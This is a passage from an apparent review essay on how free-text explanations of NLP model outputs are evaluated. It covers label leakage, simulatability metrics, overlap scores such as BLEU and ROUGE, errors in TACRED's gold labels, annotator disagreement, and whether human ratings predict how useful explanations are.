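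On a second dataset, about health claims, the annotators found every explanation sufficient. One annotator matched the verdict for 15 of the 30 unedited explanations and 12 of the 30 rewritten ones, about what random guessing between true and false would give. Jolly and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the explanations help people find the verdict. Supporting that conclusion would require a third condition in which annotators read the claim with no explanation. Neither experiment had one, so an annotator who remembered the news story could give the right verdict whatever the explanation contained. Similarly, anyone who has heard of Balliol could guess per:schools_attended from "Lind spent time at Balliol" or from the original sentence alone.

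### Reading only the explanation

One way to keep readers' own understanding of the sentence from influencing their judgment is to hide the sentence as well. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) did this with a neural network in *e-SNLI*, a dataset of crowdworkers' explanations for about 570,000 sentence pairs. They trained the network to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time.

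That is surprisingly high, since a good explanation can fit more than one label. In an example from Camburu and colleagues, "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and also why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". But the crowdworkers knew the label before they wrote, and Camburu and colleagues had asked them for explanations that make sense on their own. The wording also tends to vary with the label. For example, explanations of neutral pairs often have the form "Just because … doesn't mean …". Camburu and colleagues had workers rewrite the 11% of explanations that came closest to such templates, but "does not imply" is still a strong hint of the label.

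A classifier like this can check half a million explanations and detect ones that argue for the wrong label, but it doesn't measure whether the reasons are good. When Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the human explanations by hand, they found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment. The classifier failed on only about 3% of the test set, so many faulty explanations must still have revealed their label. It would also accept an explanation copied from an unrelated pair of sentences with the same label, because its input doesn't include the sentences.

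Label leakage occurs when the wording of an explanation gives away the label without giving a reason for it. For the sentence "Lind went up to Balliol in 1931", an extreme case is "The relation is schools attended, because Lind attended this school." A classifier or a human guesser would recover the label from this explanation every time, even if the sentence were "Lind visited Balliol in 1931" and the label were wrong. The human might do worse with a much better explanation, which is that "went up" means Lind began studying there.

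### Adjusting for leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to separate what an explanation contributes from how much it reveals the answer. An observer, called the simulator, tries to predict the model's own answer, whether or not that answer matches the gold label. The simulator does this from the input and the explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone.

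For example i, let aᵢ be 1 if the simulator is right with both the input and the explanation, and 0 if it is wrong. Let bᵢ be the same for the input alone. The difference aᵢ − bᵢ is then 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the opposite, and 0 if it made no difference. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator is right with the explanation alone. The score, abbreviated LAS, is

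LAS₁ = average of aᵢ − bᵢ over the leaking explanations

LAS₀ = average of aᵢ − bᵢ over the non-leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Suppose 80 of a model's 100 explanations leak and 20 don't.

| | Leaking (80) | Non-leaking (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the input alone | 60 | 10 |
| Right from the input and the explanation | 76 | 9 |
| Average change | +0.20 | −0.05 |

The simulator is right 85 times with explanations and 70 times without them, an improvement of 15 percentage points. The LAS is (0.20 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.075, or 7.5 points. The LAS is lower than the raw improvement because it weights the two groups equally, and the explanations that didn't give away the answer slightly reduced the simulator's accuracy.

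Because the two groups are weighted equally, each explanation in the smaller group has more effect on the score. A change of 1 in a single non-leaking explanation moves this LAS by 2.5 points, while the same change in a leaking one moves it by about 0.6. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, as do about 85% of those for everyday questions in CoS-E, so the imbalance can be far larger. If only three explanations in a hundred were non-leaking, a change of 1 in any of them would move LAS by almost 17 points.

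Hase and colleagues also define leakage broadly enough to include good explanations. The simulator could recover per:schools_attended from "Lind began a degree there" too, even though that explanation gives a good reason. They write that they don't take leakage to mean that an explanation is bad. Their measure only keeps leaking explanations from dominating the average.

The simulator was a language model, T5. On the everyday questions, one system's explanations let T5 predict 92.3% of the system's answers, slightly more than the 90.1% for human explanations. But the system's LAS was −1.3, indistinguishable from zero, while the humans' was 14.7. The simulator's accuracy alone would have made the system look better than people at explaining.

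To check the simulator, three of the researchers did its task themselves on 600 examples. In 78% of cases, they agreed with T5 on whether an explanation leaked. Their LAS values for individual examples matched T5's less well, with a rank correlation of 0.29, so it seems safer to use the score to compare systems than to pick out bad explanations.

Hase and colleagues also collected 902 ratings from crowdworkers on a five-point scale. The ratings had no clear relation to LAS. Among the simulator's three kinds of prediction, success with the explanation alone (leakage) best predicted a high rating. The differences were small (3.21 for leaking and 3.02 for non-leaking explanations on the sentence pairs, and 2.58 and 2.44 on the everyday questions), and good explanations often do leak. Still, the differences suggest that leaking doesn't lower an explanation's ordinary quality ratings and may even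 raise them.

To use this method for label alignment, one could ask the simulator to predict the gold label instead of the model's answer. The score would then show whether explanations lead a reader towards the gold label, beyond what the reader could work out from the sentence alone. The fact-checking experiments lacked this control.

### Comparing with a gold explanation

If the dataset contains gold explanations, a program can measure how closely the model's text resembles them. The usual scores count shared words and short phrases. BLEU is based on how much of the model's text also appears in the reference, and ROUGE puts more weight on how much of the reference appears in the model's text. These scores are quick to compute and repeatable, but a single word can change which label an explanation supports. Suppose the gold explanation is "Balliol is a college, so Lind studied there." The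 explanation "Balliol is a college, so Lind worked there" matches seven of its eight words but supports the wrong label. "He began a degree at Oxford" supports the right label but shares only the word "a" with the gold explanation.

Embedding similarity is meant to help match different wordings of a similar meaning. A program converts words or whole texts into lists of numbers and compares the lists. It is trained to give similar numbers to similar meanings, so it should place "began a degree" close to "studied", though it will probably also place "studied" fairly close to "worked".

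Camburu and colleagues had three human explanations for each test example, so they could score one against the other two. Human explanations got a BLEU score of 22.51 and their first model's got 22.40, but when they graded the model's explanations by hand, only 34.68% were correct. Two later versions scored 24.14 and 27.58, with 49.8% and 64.27% correct. BLEU ranked the three versions in the same order as hand grading, but even the best version, which beat the human score, got more than a third of its explanations wrong. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), papers that use e-SNLI now usually draw 50 to 100 gold explanations at random and compare them with the model's by hand.

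ROUGE can even rank two systems in the wrong order. In Atanasova and colleagues' study, a system trained only on summaries scored higher than one also trained on verdicts, by 35.70 to 35.13. Yet people ranked the second system's explanations higher for coverage and overall quality, and found the right verdict from them more often. The ROUGE gap is small, but a repetition gives the human preference some support. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024) had three new people rank the explanations for coverage, and the system trained on verdicts again did better.

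Kayser and colleagues compared ten automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 explanations. BERTScore, which uses embeddings, had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.293. Correlations were higher for simple questions about photographs, where METEOR, a word-matching score, reached 0.438. For questions about film scenes, which require some speculation about what people are thinking, no score got above 0.138. This makes sense, because the more reasons there are for an answer, the less likely two people are to choose the same one.

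Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied systems submitted to the public leaderboard for HotpotQA. In this task, a system answers a question from parts of ten Wikipedia articles and lists the sentences that support its answer. These sentences serve as the explanation, and the leaderboard score combines the accuracy of the answer with the overlap between the listed sentences and the gold sentences. Schuff and colleagues tested ten real systems and five artificial ones, which they made by combining gold or random answers with gold sentences, random sentences or all the sentences. Each of 75 crowdworkers rated 25 answers from one system, so every system had five raters.

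Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. In an overall usability questionnaire, seven of the ten real systems scored higher than the gold answers with gold explanations. So did an artificial system that gave the right answer followed by every sentence of all ten extracts, about 41 sentences where the gold explanation has two or three. With five raters per system, it would be rash to draw conclusions from small gaps like the one between this system (85.8) and gold (83.3). Raters also found the gold explanations more helpful for checking the answer, scoring them 6.2 out of 7 against 5.6 for the artificial system. Still, the sentences the dataset counts as the ideal explanation were not obviously what these readers wanted.

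The leaderboard score also matched the ratings less closely for newer systems than for older ones. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. With ten real systems spread over several years, the difference could also be due to chance.

They propose three remedies. Researchers should check automatic scores against human ratings, and repeat the check as systems change. Researchers should also keep doing human evaluations even when a score has passed that check. Finally, they should report several scores without averaging them and rank systems by "Pareto fronts". A system belongs to the first front if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

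Pareto fronts avoid arbitrary weights, but someone still has to decide which scores matter, as Schuff and colleagues' own results show. Eight systems share first place on the human ratings, including the artificial system that pairs gold explanations with random answers. That system ranks first because no other system required both as little mental effort and as little time from its raters.

Another remedy is to use several gold explanations, which would meet Herrewijnen and colleagues' objection to relying on one. They also want subject experts to check the scoring method. The method of combining the comparisons matters too. If five people explain the Balliol sentence by the meaning of "college" and five by the meaning of "went up", a model that gives one of these reasons will match half of the explanations. Averaging over all ten would penalise it for not giving both, so taking the best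 match is fairer. Neither method would fix the confusion between "studied" and "worked".

When explanations are highlights, annotators and models at least choose from the same words. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, asked four models to mark the words that justified their answers. On English film reviews, three of the models agreed with people fairly well, with Cohen's kappas of 0.53 to 0.60. On news articles about forced labour, the kappas ranged from 0.06 to 0.44. For one set of reviews, with about eight annotators per review, they averaged the annotators' choices and applied a cut-off of one half. This produces a single reference but leaves out any valid reason that only a minority noticed.

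### What to do with wrong answers

Brandl and Eberle asked for highlights only when the model had answered correctly. Camburu and colleagues similarly scored their first model's explanations only where its label was right, reasoning that a model couldn't produce a correct explanation for a wrong label. The model got 80 of the first 100 labels right, and the 34.68% is the share of correct explanations among those 80.

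Kayser and colleagues put the same assumption into a formula. Let S_T be the system's score on the task, usually the share of right answers, and let S_E be the average explanation score for the examples it answered correctly. The overall score is

S_O = S_T × S_E

They state that S_O, the product of S_T and S_E, equals the average explanation score over all examples if every explanation of a wrong answer gets 0. Suppose the system answers n of N questions correctly and its explanations for those n questions have a total score of X. Then S_T = n/N and S_E = X/n, so S_O = X/N, which is that average. The equality is exact only when S_T is the share of correct answers. On VQA-X, one of their three datasets, S_T can include partial credit for an answer, so the product only approximates the average.

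The formula stops a system from scoring high by explaining a few easy answers well and failing at everything else. But it can hide which part of the system is weak. On VQA-X, a system called RVT had the second-best explanation score of the four systems, 67.1, and the worst overall score, 46.0, because it answered fewer questions correctly.

Reporting S_E separately helps, but the comparison still isn't fair because each system's explanations come from a different set of questions. On the film scenes, the weakest system answered 39.0% correctly and the strongest 69.8%, so the weakest was probably explaining easier questions on average. Kayser and colleagues considered using only questions that all four systems had answered correctly, but this would have biased the comparison towards questions the weakest system could answer. Instead, they shuffled the test questions once and took the first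 300 that each system got right.

The more serious objection is that every explanation of a wrong answer gets a zero. Kayser and colleagues themselves call this a simplified scenario. Camburu and colleagues describe a case in which their model overlooked the words "facing the camera", chose neutral instead of entailment, and gave an explanation that would have been correct without those words. That explanation would be useful to anyone trying to improve the model. A clearer example comes from HotpotQA, where Schuff and colleagues paired random answers with gold explanations. Raters still gave the explanations 5.4 out of 7 for helping them decide whether the answer was correct. The explanations helped raters recognize wrong answers, yet the leaderboard score for this combination was 0.02 out of 1.

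Scoring only the explanations of correct answers leaves out how a model explains its errors, which may be when people most need an explanation. Scoring every explanation against the gold label mixes the quality of the explanations with the quality of the answers, because a clear explanation of a wrong answer fails along with a muddled one. Scoring every explanation against the model's own answer ignores whether that answer is correct, so a model could get a perfect score even if all its answers were wrong.

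It is better to score explanations for right and wrong answers separately. For wrong answers, raters can record whether the explanation supports the model's answer, the gold label or neither. An explanation that supports the gold label when the answer is wrong deserves special attention because it contradicts the model's answer. If a model is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 100 explanations will contain only about ten for wrong answers, so researchers would have to sample extra errors.

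## How far can the gold labels be trusted?

Researchers who score the explanations of right and wrong answers separately usually rely on the gold labels to tell them which answers are wrong. Three groups have checked the labels in TACRED. One found about 7% of them wrong, another changed half of the difficult ones, and the third changed 24%. These figures differ partly because the groups checked different examples and one of them also changed the definitions.

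### Three checks of TACRED

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2017) introduced TACRED in *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling*. Crowdworkers read a sentence with two marked entities and chose from a list of relations that fitted the entities' types, such as person and city, or chose "no relation". The paper's supplement, *TACRED Data Collection and Validation*, describes two checks. In the first, one of the researchers examined 300 examples and judged 93.3% of the labels right, with a confidence interval of 89.9% to 95.9%. In the second, five workers labelled each of 761 examples. All five agreed on 74.2%, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.54, partly because most examples have no relation and workers would often agree on that by chance.

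In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) checked the labels that seemed most likely to be wrong. They ran 49 models on the development and test sets and selected the roughly 5,000 examples that at least half of the models got wrong. Two annotators with a background in linguistics then chose labels from a list that included the original label and the models' answers, without being told which was which. A third annotator settled disagreements. The annotators changed 49.9% of these labels in the test set and 52.1% in the development set. In a control group of examples that most models got right, they changed 8.9% and 8.1%.

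Some of the labeling mistakes were obvious. In one sentence, Alan Gross "was arrested at the Havana airport", but the gold label listed Havana as a city where he lived. Another sentence called Benjamin Chertoff the cousin of Michael Chertoff, but crowdworkers had missed the family relation.

Alt and colleagues changed 998 of the 15,509 labels in the test set, or 6.4%. That is close to the 6.7% error rate that the creators' own check implies. The real rate is probably somewhat higher, since Alt and colleagues did not check most of the test set.

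These corrections raised the 49 models' average F1 score from 62.1 to 70.1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's predicted relations that match the gold labels) and recall (the share of the gold relations that the model predicts). Correct answers of "no relation" don't count toward it. Only 3,325 test examples originally had a relation, so 998 changes could move the score this much.

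In *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) had crowdworkers re-annotate the whole TACRED dataset. Workers first had to get a perfect score on a test, and one in every five sentences they saw had a known answer. The new labels differ from the old ones for 23.9% of sentences, and Stoica and colleagues call all of those old labels incorrect.

That goes too far, because Re-TACRED also changed what some labels mean. The labels for an organisation's headquarters now cover any place where it has a branch or office. The label for a person's alternate names now covers pronouns, so it applies to "Holly" and "her" in a sentence about Holly's jewelry. Sentences with such pairs make up nearly 10% of TACRED, so this change could account for up to about 10 of the 23.9 percentage points. The two rechecks also differed in which kind of change was more common. Of Alt and colleagues' changes, 49% replaced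 a relation with "no relation" and 36% did the reverse. In Re-TACRED, the figures were 16.1% and 75.3%.

Three models scored 14.3 points higher on average when Stoica and colleagues trained and tested them on the new dataset instead of the old one. Corrected test labels explain only a small part of this gain. On relations whose definitions had stayed the same, models trained on the old labels scored 2.2 to 3.9 points higher on the new test labels than on the old ones. The rest presumably comes from better training labels, the new definitions and the removal of about 13,700 confusing sentences.

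### Why errors gather where model and label disagree

Suppose 100 of 1,000 gold labels are wrong, and a model answers 90% of the items correctly whether or not the gold label is right.

| | Gold label right | Gold label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 810 | 90 |
| Model wrong | 90 | 10 |

The model's answer differs from a correct gold label 90 times and from a wrong one 90 times. In ten other cases both the answer and the label are wrong. We leave these aside because the two may or may not match. Half of the gold labels that differ from the model's answer are therefore wrong, compared with 10% of all gold labels.

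More generally, if a share e of the labels is wrong and the model is right with probability a, the share of disagreements in which the label is at fault is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The share of a model's apparent errors that are really errors in the labels rises with the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the share is 0.098 / (0.098 + 0.018), or 84%.

The formula assumes that model errors and label errors are independent, which is too simple. Sentences that confuse annotators are probably hard for models too, and a model trained on wrong labels may learn to repeat the mistakes. Both effects would reduce the share of disagreements that come from wrong labels. Still, Alt and colleagues changed about half of the labels that differed from most models' predictions.

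This matters particularly for explanations of false positives, in which a model reports a relation that the dataset doesn't record. (Guo and colleagues kept seeing this kind of mistake, a Yes where the gold label is "no_relation".) Suppose that the model in the example explains each of its 180 apparent errors with a reason that supports its own answer. Raters who score agreement with the gold label will fail all 180, including 90 that support the correct answer. Raters who score plausibility will probably rate those 90 highly. A researcher who trusts the gold labels would then report that at least half of the model's errors come with convincing explanations, and might conclude that the model is good at justifying wrong answers, even though those 90 answers were right.

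### Mistakes, levels of detail and different readings

In *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023) had crowdworkers check relations that the language model GPT-3 found in a text but that counted as false positives because they didn't match the gold list. The workers judged whether each relation could "be reasonably derived from the text", and it counted as valid only if all three workers who saw it agreed. By this standard, 108 of 209 false positives were valid on a dataset about the side effects of drugs, and 92 of 183 on CoNLL, a dataset of news sentences.

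A model's answer can be reasonable even when the gold label is correct, so half of the gold labels in question were not necessarily mistakes. At least three different problems can cause a mismatch.

**The label may be wrong.** *GenRES* (2024) gives an example from another dataset, where the mining company Barrick Gold is labelled as a person who lived in Toronto. Mistakes like this can start before anyone chooses a relation. Stoica and colleagues found that about 5% of 1,000 TACRED examples had the wrong type for at least one entity, such as "person" for the Thomas More Law Center. The original crowdworkers saw only relations that fitted the recorded types, so the right one might not have been on their list. An explanation shouldn't lose marks for contradicting a wrong label.

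**A gold label may be correct but at a different level of detail from the model's answer.** In one of Wadhwa and colleagues' examples, the gold list places the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina. GPT-3 placed it in Aiken, and Aiken in South Carolina. Exact matching counts the gold relation as missed, although it follows from what GPT-3 wrote. In another example, the gold relation is that Jack Ruby killed Oswald, while GPT-3 wrote that Ruby shot Oswald. The source sentence mentions only the shooting and an ambulance, so GPT-3's version is arguably closer to the text.

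The marked entities usually determine whether TACRED's city or country headquarters label applies, since Frankfurt is a city and Germany is a country. Singapore is both, so both labels fit a bank with headquarters there, and "the bank is based in Singapore" is a good reason for either. A rater who marks that explanation down for supporting the non-gold label is enforcing a convention of the dataset. That may be sensible, but the model hasn't misunderstood the sentence.

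**Competent readers may understand the text differently.** Researchers have studied this mostly in natural language inference, where they call it human label variation. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, discuss a premise about an author who began with "hunches or hypotheses" about what can go wrong in managing an agency and what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Of eight annotators, four chose neutral and four chose contradiction. One annotator who chose neutral wrote that the text doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic. One who chose contradiction gave almost the same reason, that the text doesn't call them unrealistic.

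If the gold label is neutral, it is unclear how a rater should score the second person's explanation, because the reason fits neutral better than the label its writer chose. Hong and colleagues also found the reverse, where people choose the same label for different reasons. They sorted explanations into eight categories, such as "absence of mention" and "factual knowledge". On items where all four annotators chose the same label, two annotators' reasons fell into the same category 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in another.

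Disagreement doesn't always mean that people are unsure. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five people relabel 225 sentence pairs from SNLI, the dataset on which e-SNLI is built. All 225 originally had the label neutral. The five were unanimous on only 105, and for 31 pairs the majority now chose entailment. On a scale from 1 to 6, average confidence was 5.39 for unanimous pairs and still 4.67 where annotators split three to two. (Riedler and colleagues picked pairs for a comparison with images, so these rates may not hold for SNLI as a whole.)

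Gold labels also depend on who annotates. In Hong and colleagues' study, one annotator chose neutral for nearly 60% of their labels and another for 44%, although both worked on the same items. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) takes such differences as evidence that disagreement reflects individual annotators' lasting habits as well as ambiguous texts. Different annotators could therefore have produced different gold labels without anyone making a mistake.

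### Telling error from variation

In practice it can be hard to say which problem one is looking at. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement. In their basic model, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t is

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the true label, βⱼ is error due to the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the annotator's lasting tendency, and σᵢⱼₜ is a momentary slip. (Labels aren't numbers, so the addition is schematic.) Asking more people helps with individual habits and slips, but not with βⱼ, because a confusing sentence can mislead everyone in the same way. Chew and colleagues also consider a version in which each annotator can have a different true label, and then a majority vote may discard answers that were never errors.

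Explanations offer another way to separate the two. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs and give a reason for every label. At least a month later, the same people judged whether each reason made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still thought their own reason made sense.

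By this test, 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%) had at least one erroneous label. The pairs came from a collection chosen for disagreement, so the rate would probably be lower elsewhere. Removing the errors lowered the average number of labels per pair only from 1.76 to 1.50, so some pairs still had more than one.

The result also depends on whether a label's author or the other annotators decide if it is valid. In one item, the premise is that newspaper inserts might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator who had chosen contradiction later rejected their own reason, but two of the other three accepted it, so the label is valid by their vote but not by its author's judgment.

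### What to do about disputed labels

The obvious remedy is to correct the labels, and the Stanford NLP Group, which created TACRED, links to Alt and colleagues' revision on its project page. Rechecking the items that models get wrong finds errors efficiently, but it misses label errors that the models also make. The control group gives some idea of the errors that remain, but it can't be used to estimate an overall rate because 95% of its test examples had a relation, compared with about a fifth of the whole test set.

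Wadhwa and colleagues had no such control. They reviewed only disagreements, so corrections could only raise the model's score. They included these judgments in the scores they reported for large language models, so an older system scored by exact matching would look worse than an equally good language model.

Another option is to accept several labels. Alt and colleagues gave the phrase "a 60-year-old native of Potomac" two labels, city of birth and city of residence. Stoica and colleagues ruled that "native" indicates birth, not residence, so an explanation that argues for residence would pass under the first revision and fail under the second. Two labels seem more reasonable where a sentence really expresses two relations, which Alt and colleagues found in only about 3% of the difficult test examples. Accepting more labels also makes chance matches more likely. With an average of 1.50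 accepted labels out of three, as in VariErr, a random guess would be right half the time instead of a third of the time.

Researchers can also let raters contest a label while they score explanations. It would be safest to ask raters for their own label before showing them the model's answer and explanation, since a persuasive explanation might change their minds. A rater who contests a label should also say whether it is wrong, at the wrong level of detail, or one of several fair readings. Raters should also check labels that match the model's answer, or the review will favour the model, as Wadhwa and colleagues' review did.

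Reporting scores with and without the contested items would then show how much the result depends on them. In the example of 1,000 items, leaving aside the ten where both are wrong, the model's explanations agree with the gold label on 810 of 990 items, or 82%. If raters correctly contest the 90 wrong labels that the model contradicts, the score without those items is 810 of 900, or 90%. Reporting only the 90% would be misleading if the contested items were mostly difficult sentences, because removing them makes the test easier.

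### The case for keeping fixed labels

Fixed labels let researchers compare a new model with one from five years ago, which is impossible if every study corrects the test in its own way. Annotators also chose the labels before the model answered, so a persuasive explanation can't influence their choices.

Users may also need strict labels. Someone building a database of headquarters doesn't want a list of branch offices, however reasonable the model's explanation for including them. TACRED's guidelines similarly exclude spokespeople from an organisation's top members or employees. Many readers would include them, and someone answering Wadhwa and colleagues' question about what one can reasonably derive probably would too. Of the 1,017 remaining errors that Alt and colleagues analysed after correcting the labels, 96 came from inferences that the guidelines forbid. An explanation that relies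 on such an inference may be sensible, but it doesn't support the right label under the scheme.

Wrong labels do not necessarily invalidate a comparison between models, either. Alt and colleagues tested four models that had played no part in choosing the difficult examples. The models scored 59.5, 67.4, 70.8 and 71.5 on the original labels and 66.5, 75.3, 78.0 and 79.3 on the corrected labels, so their ranking did not change. Comparisons on particular kinds of relation are less reliable. Stoica and colleagues found that, for relations between two people, one model beat another by 10 points on TACRED but lost to it by one point on Re-TACRED.

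## Do higher ratings mean a more useful explanation?

A rating is an opinion, even when the gold labels are sound and the raters agree. An explanation's usefulness depends on what someone needs it for. A person answering a question may want help finding the right answer, while a person who relies on a model may want to know what it will do with other inputs. Researchers can measure both kinds of usefulness directly, and some have also collected ratings to see whether higher-rated explanations are more useful.

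### Helping a classifier find the right answer

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, measured how much explanations help a separate classifier. They trained two versions of GPT-2, a very small language model by today's standards, to write explanations for ECQA and e-SNLI. One version only wrote explanations, and the other also learned to predict the label. The classifier read each question with a possible answer and an explanation, and judged whether the answer was right. ECQA questions have five possible answers, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.2.

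Three of the researchers rated explanations for 200 examples from each dataset. They answered yes or no to five questions: whether the explanation was well formed, supported the label, was factually correct, gave valid reasoning for the label and added new information. These are some of the results for ECQA:

| Source of the explanations | Supports the label | Factually correct | Valid reasoning | Classifier's accuracy |
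|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | – | 0.338 |
| GPT-2, explanations only | 51.3% | 44.3% | 28.5% | 0.460 |
| GPT-2, explanations and labels | 32.0% | 33.3% | 10.7% | 0.468 |
| Gold explanations | 68.2% | 59.3% | 49.0% | 0.945 |

The raters found valid reasoning nearly three times as often in the first model's explanations as in the second's, yet the classifier did equally well with both. Kunz and colleagues suspect that the second model's inventions gave the classifier useful hints, though they did not test this. In one example, the question is how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake, and the proposed answer is "painful memories". The first model wrote, sensibly, that painful memories is not a feeling. The second wrote, "A person who is in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person", which is nonsense, but the word "embarrassed" might point the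 classifier towards a better answer. Kunz and colleagues also acknowledge that the second model may sometimes have predicted the wrong label and then explained that label, which would lower its ratings.

This comparison doesn't fully support the paper's title. It involves only two models on one dataset, and the gold explanations, which had the best ratings, were also by far the most useful. That could be due to label leakage, since some gold explanations for wrong answers just state that the answer is not a correct option. On e-SNLI, the two models had similar ratings and similar accuracies, so their results there don't really test whether ratings matter. Still, the study shows that explanations with very different ratings can be equally useful.

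The e-SNLI results also show that usefulness depends on the task. Raters found valid reasoning in about two thirds of the generated explanations, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 0.898 without explanations to about 0.865 with them. On ECQA, only a tenth of the explanations had valid reasoning, yet they raised accuracy by 13 percentage points. The classifier already did well on e-SNLI, so explanations could add little and could still introduce mistakes.

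Raters found valid reasoning in only 49% of ECQA's gold explanations. They also agreed less about these than about the generated ones, with a Krippendorff's alpha for validity of 0.18, compared with 0.48 and 0.43. Clustered ratings can't explain the low agreement, because about half of the ratings were yes. Kunz and colleagues point out that ECQA's wrong answers are often just less likely than the right one. It is hard to explain why such an answer is wrong without mentioning the better one, and raters may well differ on whether an attempt succeeds.

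### Helping a person find the right answer

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers answer a question, read an explanation from one of three language models, and answer again. Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. They counted an explanation as useful if the answer changed from wrong to right, and as not useful if the second answer was wrong. If both answers were right, they classed the explanation as "unsure", because people may not have needed it.

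On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, 17.8% of explanations were useful, 35.0% were not useful and 47.2% were classed as unsure. On OBQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, 15.3% were useful, 54.9% were not useful and 29.9% were classed as unsure.

These shares make the explanations look a little worse than they were, since no explanation can correct an answer that is already right. On StrategyQA, at most 52.8% of the first answers were wrong (17.8% plus 35.0%), so people corrected at least a third of their wrong answers after reading. On OBQA, they corrected at least a fifth. The "not useful" group includes both people who stayed wrong and people who gave up a right answer, and the second outcome is much more worrying.

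One of the useful explanations concerns whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It dates the start of the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. Both dates are wrong (the movement flourished in the 1920s, and Capone was born in 1899), but anyone who believes them will correctly answer yes. A rater who checks facts should reject this explanation.

Joshi and colleagues also had people judge the StrategyQA explanations on eight properties, including grammar, factual accuracy and novelty. No single property or pair of properties was enough to identify the useful explanations. A combination of six had a small positive association with usefulness. The two it left out were coherence and support for the model's answer, the property that Narang and colleagues asked their raters to judge. Leaving out support makes sense, because the models answered only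 57% to 67% of the questions correctly, and good support for a wrong answer doesn't help anyone find the right one.

Similarity to the gold explanation was no better an indicator of usefulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the two was 0.041 for StrategyQA and 0.055 for OBQA.

### Predicting what the model will do

A person who wants to understand a model needs to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests of whether explanations help with this. The counterfactual test has four steps:

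1. A participant reads an input, its gold label and the model's answer.
2. The participant reads an edited version of the input and predicts the model's answer to it.
3. The participant predicts the same answers again, this time with an explanation of the model's answer to the original input.
4. The researchers compare both sets of predictions with what the model really answers.

In the forward test, participants study 16 examples of the model's answers and then predict its answers to new inputs. They then study the same 16 examples with explanations and predict the answers to the new inputs again. The improvement from the first round to the second measures how much the explanations help.

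Both tests keep the explained inputs separate from the ones participants must predict, which prevents the leakage that leakage-adjusted simulatability tries to correct for afterwards. Hase and Bansal also chose inputs so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who ignores the explanations and solves the task correctly will predict 90% of its answers, but only 50% on balanced inputs. Finally, participants had to make a prediction for every input, so an explanation couldn't score well by helping with only a few easy cases.

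Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics took the tests, which used film reviews and records for predicting people's incomes. They saw five kinds of explanation, none of them free text. Most kinds produced no clear improvement. But LIME, which lists influential words or features with a weight for each, raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, and explanations that pointed to a similar example raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points.

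Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". On the income records, LIME had the highest average rating, 5.4, and raised accuracy the most. An explanation that combined several methods had the second-highest rating, 5.1, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether participants predicted better after reading explanations that they had rated highly. When a rating rose from 4 to 5, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points on the film reviews and −2.6 to +5.3 on the income records. Both intervals include zero, so they found no evidence that ratings predict accuracy. But both also include gains of about five points per step, which would add up to a large difference over a seven-point scale. Hase and Bansal therefore warn that they haven't ruled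 out a link.

### Precision and generality

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the counterfactual test to free-text explanations. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. But it answered no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, although a reader of the explanation would expect another yes.

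To measure how often this happens, Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation. A reader then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. They set aside any follow-up question for which it implied none. Let C be the set of remaining questions, h(x) the answer that the reader infers for question x, and M(x) the model's real answer. Simulation precision is the share of questions on which the two match:

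precision = (number of questions x in C with h(x) = M(x)) / (number of questions in C)

Simulation generality is greater when the questions in C are more varied. If α(x, y) is the similarity between two questions, for instance the overlap in their words, then

generality = 1 − average of α(x, y) over all pairs of different questions in C

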